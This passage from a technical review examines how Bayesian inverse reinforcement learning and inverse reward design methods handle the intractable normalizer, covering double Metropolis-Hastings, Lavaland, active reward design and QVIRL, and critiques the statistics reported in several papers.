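The K in the last exponent means that the algorithm uses one simulated trajectory K times, so it isn't an exact exchange step even if the inner chain has fully converged.

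The size of the error depends on the size of the proposed moves. Consider an example with three observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, a flat prior and perfect auxiliary draws. A move from 1.5 to 0.5 posterior standard deviations from the centre should be 2.72 times as likely to be accepted as its reverse. If the sampler uses one draw three times, the ratio is only 2.0, so it spends too much time far from the centre. For a smaller move, from 1.1 to 0.9 standard deviations, the ratio should be 1.22 and is 1.20. In this example, reusing the draw is nearly harmless when proposals are small but makes the posterior too wide when they are large.

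The version for dependent corrections doesn't have this problem, because it simulates one set of K corrections for its single joint normalizer and uses that set once. If the inner chain converges, the step is exact. Hoegerman and Losey give pseudocode only for the independent version and call the change to the dependent one straightforward. They mention a code repository, and the code there may differ from the printed algorithm. They don't report the length of the inner chain.

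### Simulated people and ten users

The simulations covered three physical tasks with two reward features each. In *Push*, the reward traded off the distance a box moved against the distance the robot travelled. In *Close*, it traded off the angle of a door against the robot's height above a table. In *Pour*, it traded off keeping a cup upright against the distance travelled. For each task, Hoegerman and Losey drew 100 reward vectors θ at random and generated three independent demonstrations from each, at β = 5 and β = 25. In preliminary runs, simulated people with β below 5 acted almost at random, and those with β above 25 always chose the best trajectory.

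They measured error as the distance between the true θ and the posterior mean. Double MH had the lowest average error in every task at both values of β, and ignoring Z had the highest. For *Push* at β = 5, the paired comparisons with double MH were:

| Compared with | t(99) | Reported p | Share of people for whom double MH was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring Z | 7.8 | < 0.001 | about 78% |
| Sampling | 3.0 | < 0.05 | about 62% |
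| Maximum | 3.7 | < 0.001 | about 64% |

The last column is calculated from the t statistics, assuming roughly normal differences. Double MH's advantage over sampling is real but modest. It also took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of outer steps on the cup example, and sampling with more trajectories might have closed some of the gap.

In the user study, Hoegerman and Losey chose θ, so they knew the true reward, and showed each participant the ideal motion for it. The robot then began with a poor trajectory, which the participant physically corrected. Each of the ten participants gave three sets of corrections in each of three tasks, with three or four features per task. Hoegerman and Losey measured the error in θ and the regret, which is the true reward of the ideal trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot learned.

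Treating the corrections as dependent reduced the error, with F(1, 29) = 10.1. The paper reports p < 0.001, but that F value gives p ≈ 0.0035. Based on the 29 degrees of freedom, the analysis also appears to have counted 30 combinations of user and task as separate subjects, although only ten people took part. Among the versions that treated corrections as dependent, double MH had lower error and regret than each alternative, with p < 0.001 for every comparison.

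These results are good evidence that double MH gives better point estimates than the three approximations as Hoegerman and Losey ran them, and the regret results show that the better estimates led to better robot behaviour. The results are much weaker evidence about uncertainty, because a posterior with the right centre but twice the right width would have scored just as well on both measures. With two features, the curvature diagnostic has only three entries, so checking the posterior's width in the simulations would have been feasible.

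### Lava, and what it tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two approximations of the normalizer in inverse reward design, which is an integral over proxy rewards. One replaced this integral with one over trajectories. The other drew a finite set of proxy weights, solved a planning problem for each, and summed the resulting terms. They found that including the candidate true reward w in the sum helped, probably because a robot planning with w achieves the highest reward under w. The added term is therefore the largest one possible, which a random set of proxies would often miss.

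The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava cells in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written reward literally.

In one version, each terrain had its own feature. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. Inverse reward design reduced the lava rate in both versions, but the results provide little evidence about how well the approximations estimate the normalizer, Z. In the first version, a program that ignored Z would also leave the weight on lava at its prior, because the training map contains no lava. In the second, it would leave the difference between the two sensors' weights at its prior, because their readings always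 matched in training.

The planner also requires little information from the posterior. At each time step, it uses the lowest reward given by any of the sampled weight vectors. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, ten independent samples include at least one negative lava weight with probability 99.9%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar reason for taking the worst case separately at each step. This requires only that, for each kind of terrain, at least one sample penalizes it, whereas taking the worst case over the whole trajectory requires a single sample that penalizes every kind.

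A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 noisy numbers per cell, whose averages depended on the terrain. The normalizer matters more here because lava no longer has a separate feature that was zero in training. The robot still largely avoided lava when the designer fitted a reward to these raw numbers using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Every method did worse when the designer instead trained a classifier for the three known terrains and rewarded its output, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

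Z(w) can also be used in planning. Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. If an arbitrary choice of units gives one action zero features, the robot will take that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried subtracting log Z(w) from each trajectory's reward, which turns the reward into a log probability. In a preliminary comparison, measuring rewards relative to the average features from training worked better. They also point out that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava.

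### Designers who write one reward per environment

Ratner and colleagues tested inverse reward design with people. Participants adjusted sliders until a simulated robot followed a displayed trajectory, using either a separate reward for each environment or one reward that had to work in all of them. The program estimated each normalizer by averaging over randomly sampled proxies, put the estimates into the likelihood, and ran a Metropolis sampler over the true reward.

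Thirty people designed rewards for a grid world with five environments, and 60 designed them for a seven-joint robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than designing a single joint reward and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Part of the reduction in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint reward. Separate design still had significantly lower regret, with F(1, 30) = 15.33 in the grid world and F(1, 59) = 54.68 for the arm.

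Follow-up studies found the clearest benefit when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, even the joint task was easy, and with all five, each separate task was nearly as hard as the joint one. The plug-in estimates were accurate enough to help choose robot behaviour. The robot planned with the posterior mean, so the results don't show whether the posterior had the right width.

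### Shrinking the normalizer by asking smaller questions

Another option is to change what the person does so that Z becomes easy to compute. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, offer the designer a short list of reward functions and ask which would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. If r is the true reward and the list contains w₁, …, w_M, the likelihood is

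P(w_j | r) = exp(β·V(w_j, r)) / Σ_k exp(β·V(w_k, r)),

where V(w_k, r) is the average true reward of a robot that plans with w_k. The sum has M terms and is exact under the model, because the designer could choose only from the list.

In their example, Alice is training a program to book flights and has already found a reward that selects the right flight from the training set. That reward doesn't reveal how much she dislikes overnight flights, because the best training flight was a daytime one. A further question can ask her to choose between a reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike and Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, the daytime flight is better by $1. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, she chooses the reward that selects it with probability 0.62, so her answer gives some evidence,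 though weak, of how much she dislikes overnight flights.

The program plans once for each of a pool of proxies, usually 100, and stores the results. It can then evaluate a million candidate true rewards against a five-item list using five million stored values, so it computes the posterior exactly, without MCMC. Full inverse reward design with a million possible proxies would need 10^12 terms. To run it exactly, Mindermann and colleagues reduced both the proxies and the candidate rewards to 10,000.

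The experiments tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features and on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Among randomly chosen lists, long ones gave better results on the first question, but after as few as five questions, short ones led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative list each time improved the results further. A greedy search that built each list by adding one reward at a time did as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

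All the users were simulated, and the program was given their β. In one experiment, the true reward included interactions between features, while the program's reward model was linear. The posterior still narrowed, but regret in new environments stayed high.

### Bayesian reward inference in 2026

Recent work has moved toward larger problems and more varied data. In *Mavrl*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with an explicit likelihood for each. Every normalizer must be correct when these likelihoods are combined. An error in the normalizer for demonstrations, for example, would change how much demonstrations count relative to the other feedback.

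Three other methods from 2026 do not use the exchange algorithm. Two model each action separately, so Z has one term per available action, and the third trains a network on simulated behaviour.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which fits a normal distribution to the Q values, the total future rewards of each action. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from a Q value gives the reward, so the method avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. It uses approximate formulas for the maximum of several normal variables and for the average action probability.

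The researchers checked QVIRL's posterior on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They compared it with 5,000 samples per grid from ValueWalk, an MCMC method that targets the exact posterior. They also included AVRIL, an earlier variational method.

| Method | Distance from ValueWalk's rewards | True reward inside 90% interval | Difference from ValueWalk's action probabilities | Return of learned policy |
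|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90.1% | 0.207 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52.1% | 0.250 | −22.2 |

A return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best possible one. QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prior's intervals would do the same if the true rewards came from the prior, but QVIRL's rewards are also much closer to the reference than AVRIL's. The agreement is weaker for action probabilities, which still differ from the reference by 0.21. QVIRL also learned the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from screen images, with average scores of 19.7 and 701, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that gives no posterior. No reference posterior was available at that scale, so the Atari scores measure only how well the program plays.

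Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer several rewards at once from demonstrations by different people. Their sampler alternates between assigning demonstrations to groups and updating each group's reward with Metropolis–Hastings. There are four actions, so each normalizer has four terms. They tested whether the sampler recovered known groups, using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 1.00 with two types of demonstrator, and 0.58 and 0.48 on two grids with three types of demonstrator, whose paths overlapped.

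The sampler recovered the groups but inferred their rewards poorly. After scaling the weight vectors to length one, the average distance between true and inferred weights was 1.355 in the two-type test, and perpendicular vectors are 1.414 apart. A single reward fitted to everyone was closer, at 1.194. Some of this error was unavoidable, because the default grid contained no blue objects and so gave no information about the weight on blue. Still, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the sampler recovered the relevant weights accurately. Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast, but the step that merged their results often split one group into several, and the agreement index fell from 0.80 to 0.14.

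Wantlin and colleagues use simulation to avoid computing the intractable Z_g of whole trajectories. Their program repeatedly draws a goal g from the prior, runs a policy trained to reach g, and trains a network to predict g from the resulting trajectory. Each goal and its trajectory are a sample from their joint distribution, so the best possible predictor is the exact posterior, including the effect of Z_g.

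This works only if the policy's trajectories follow the Boltzmann distribution for each goal. The exchange algorithm requires the same of its auxiliary draws. The network gives each step of the trajectory its own normal distribution over goals and multiplies these together. Wantlin and colleagues argue that a product over steps can represent the exact posterior, but a product of normal distributions is itself normal and so has only one peak. If a path is equally consistent with two rooms, the trained network will tend to centre its estimate between them, possibly on the wall that separates them.

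The experiments used simulated robots. The method received one demonstration at a time, 2,000 in all, and its score was the share of the demonstrator's reward that the imitator earned. It outperformed earlier methods that were also trained without demonstrations, including the one that ignores Z_g. The demonstrators were policies trained by a closely related algorithm, and the score depends on the learned policy and its exploration as well as the inferred goal. A good score therefore shows that the whole system imitates well, but not that its posterior over goals is accurate.
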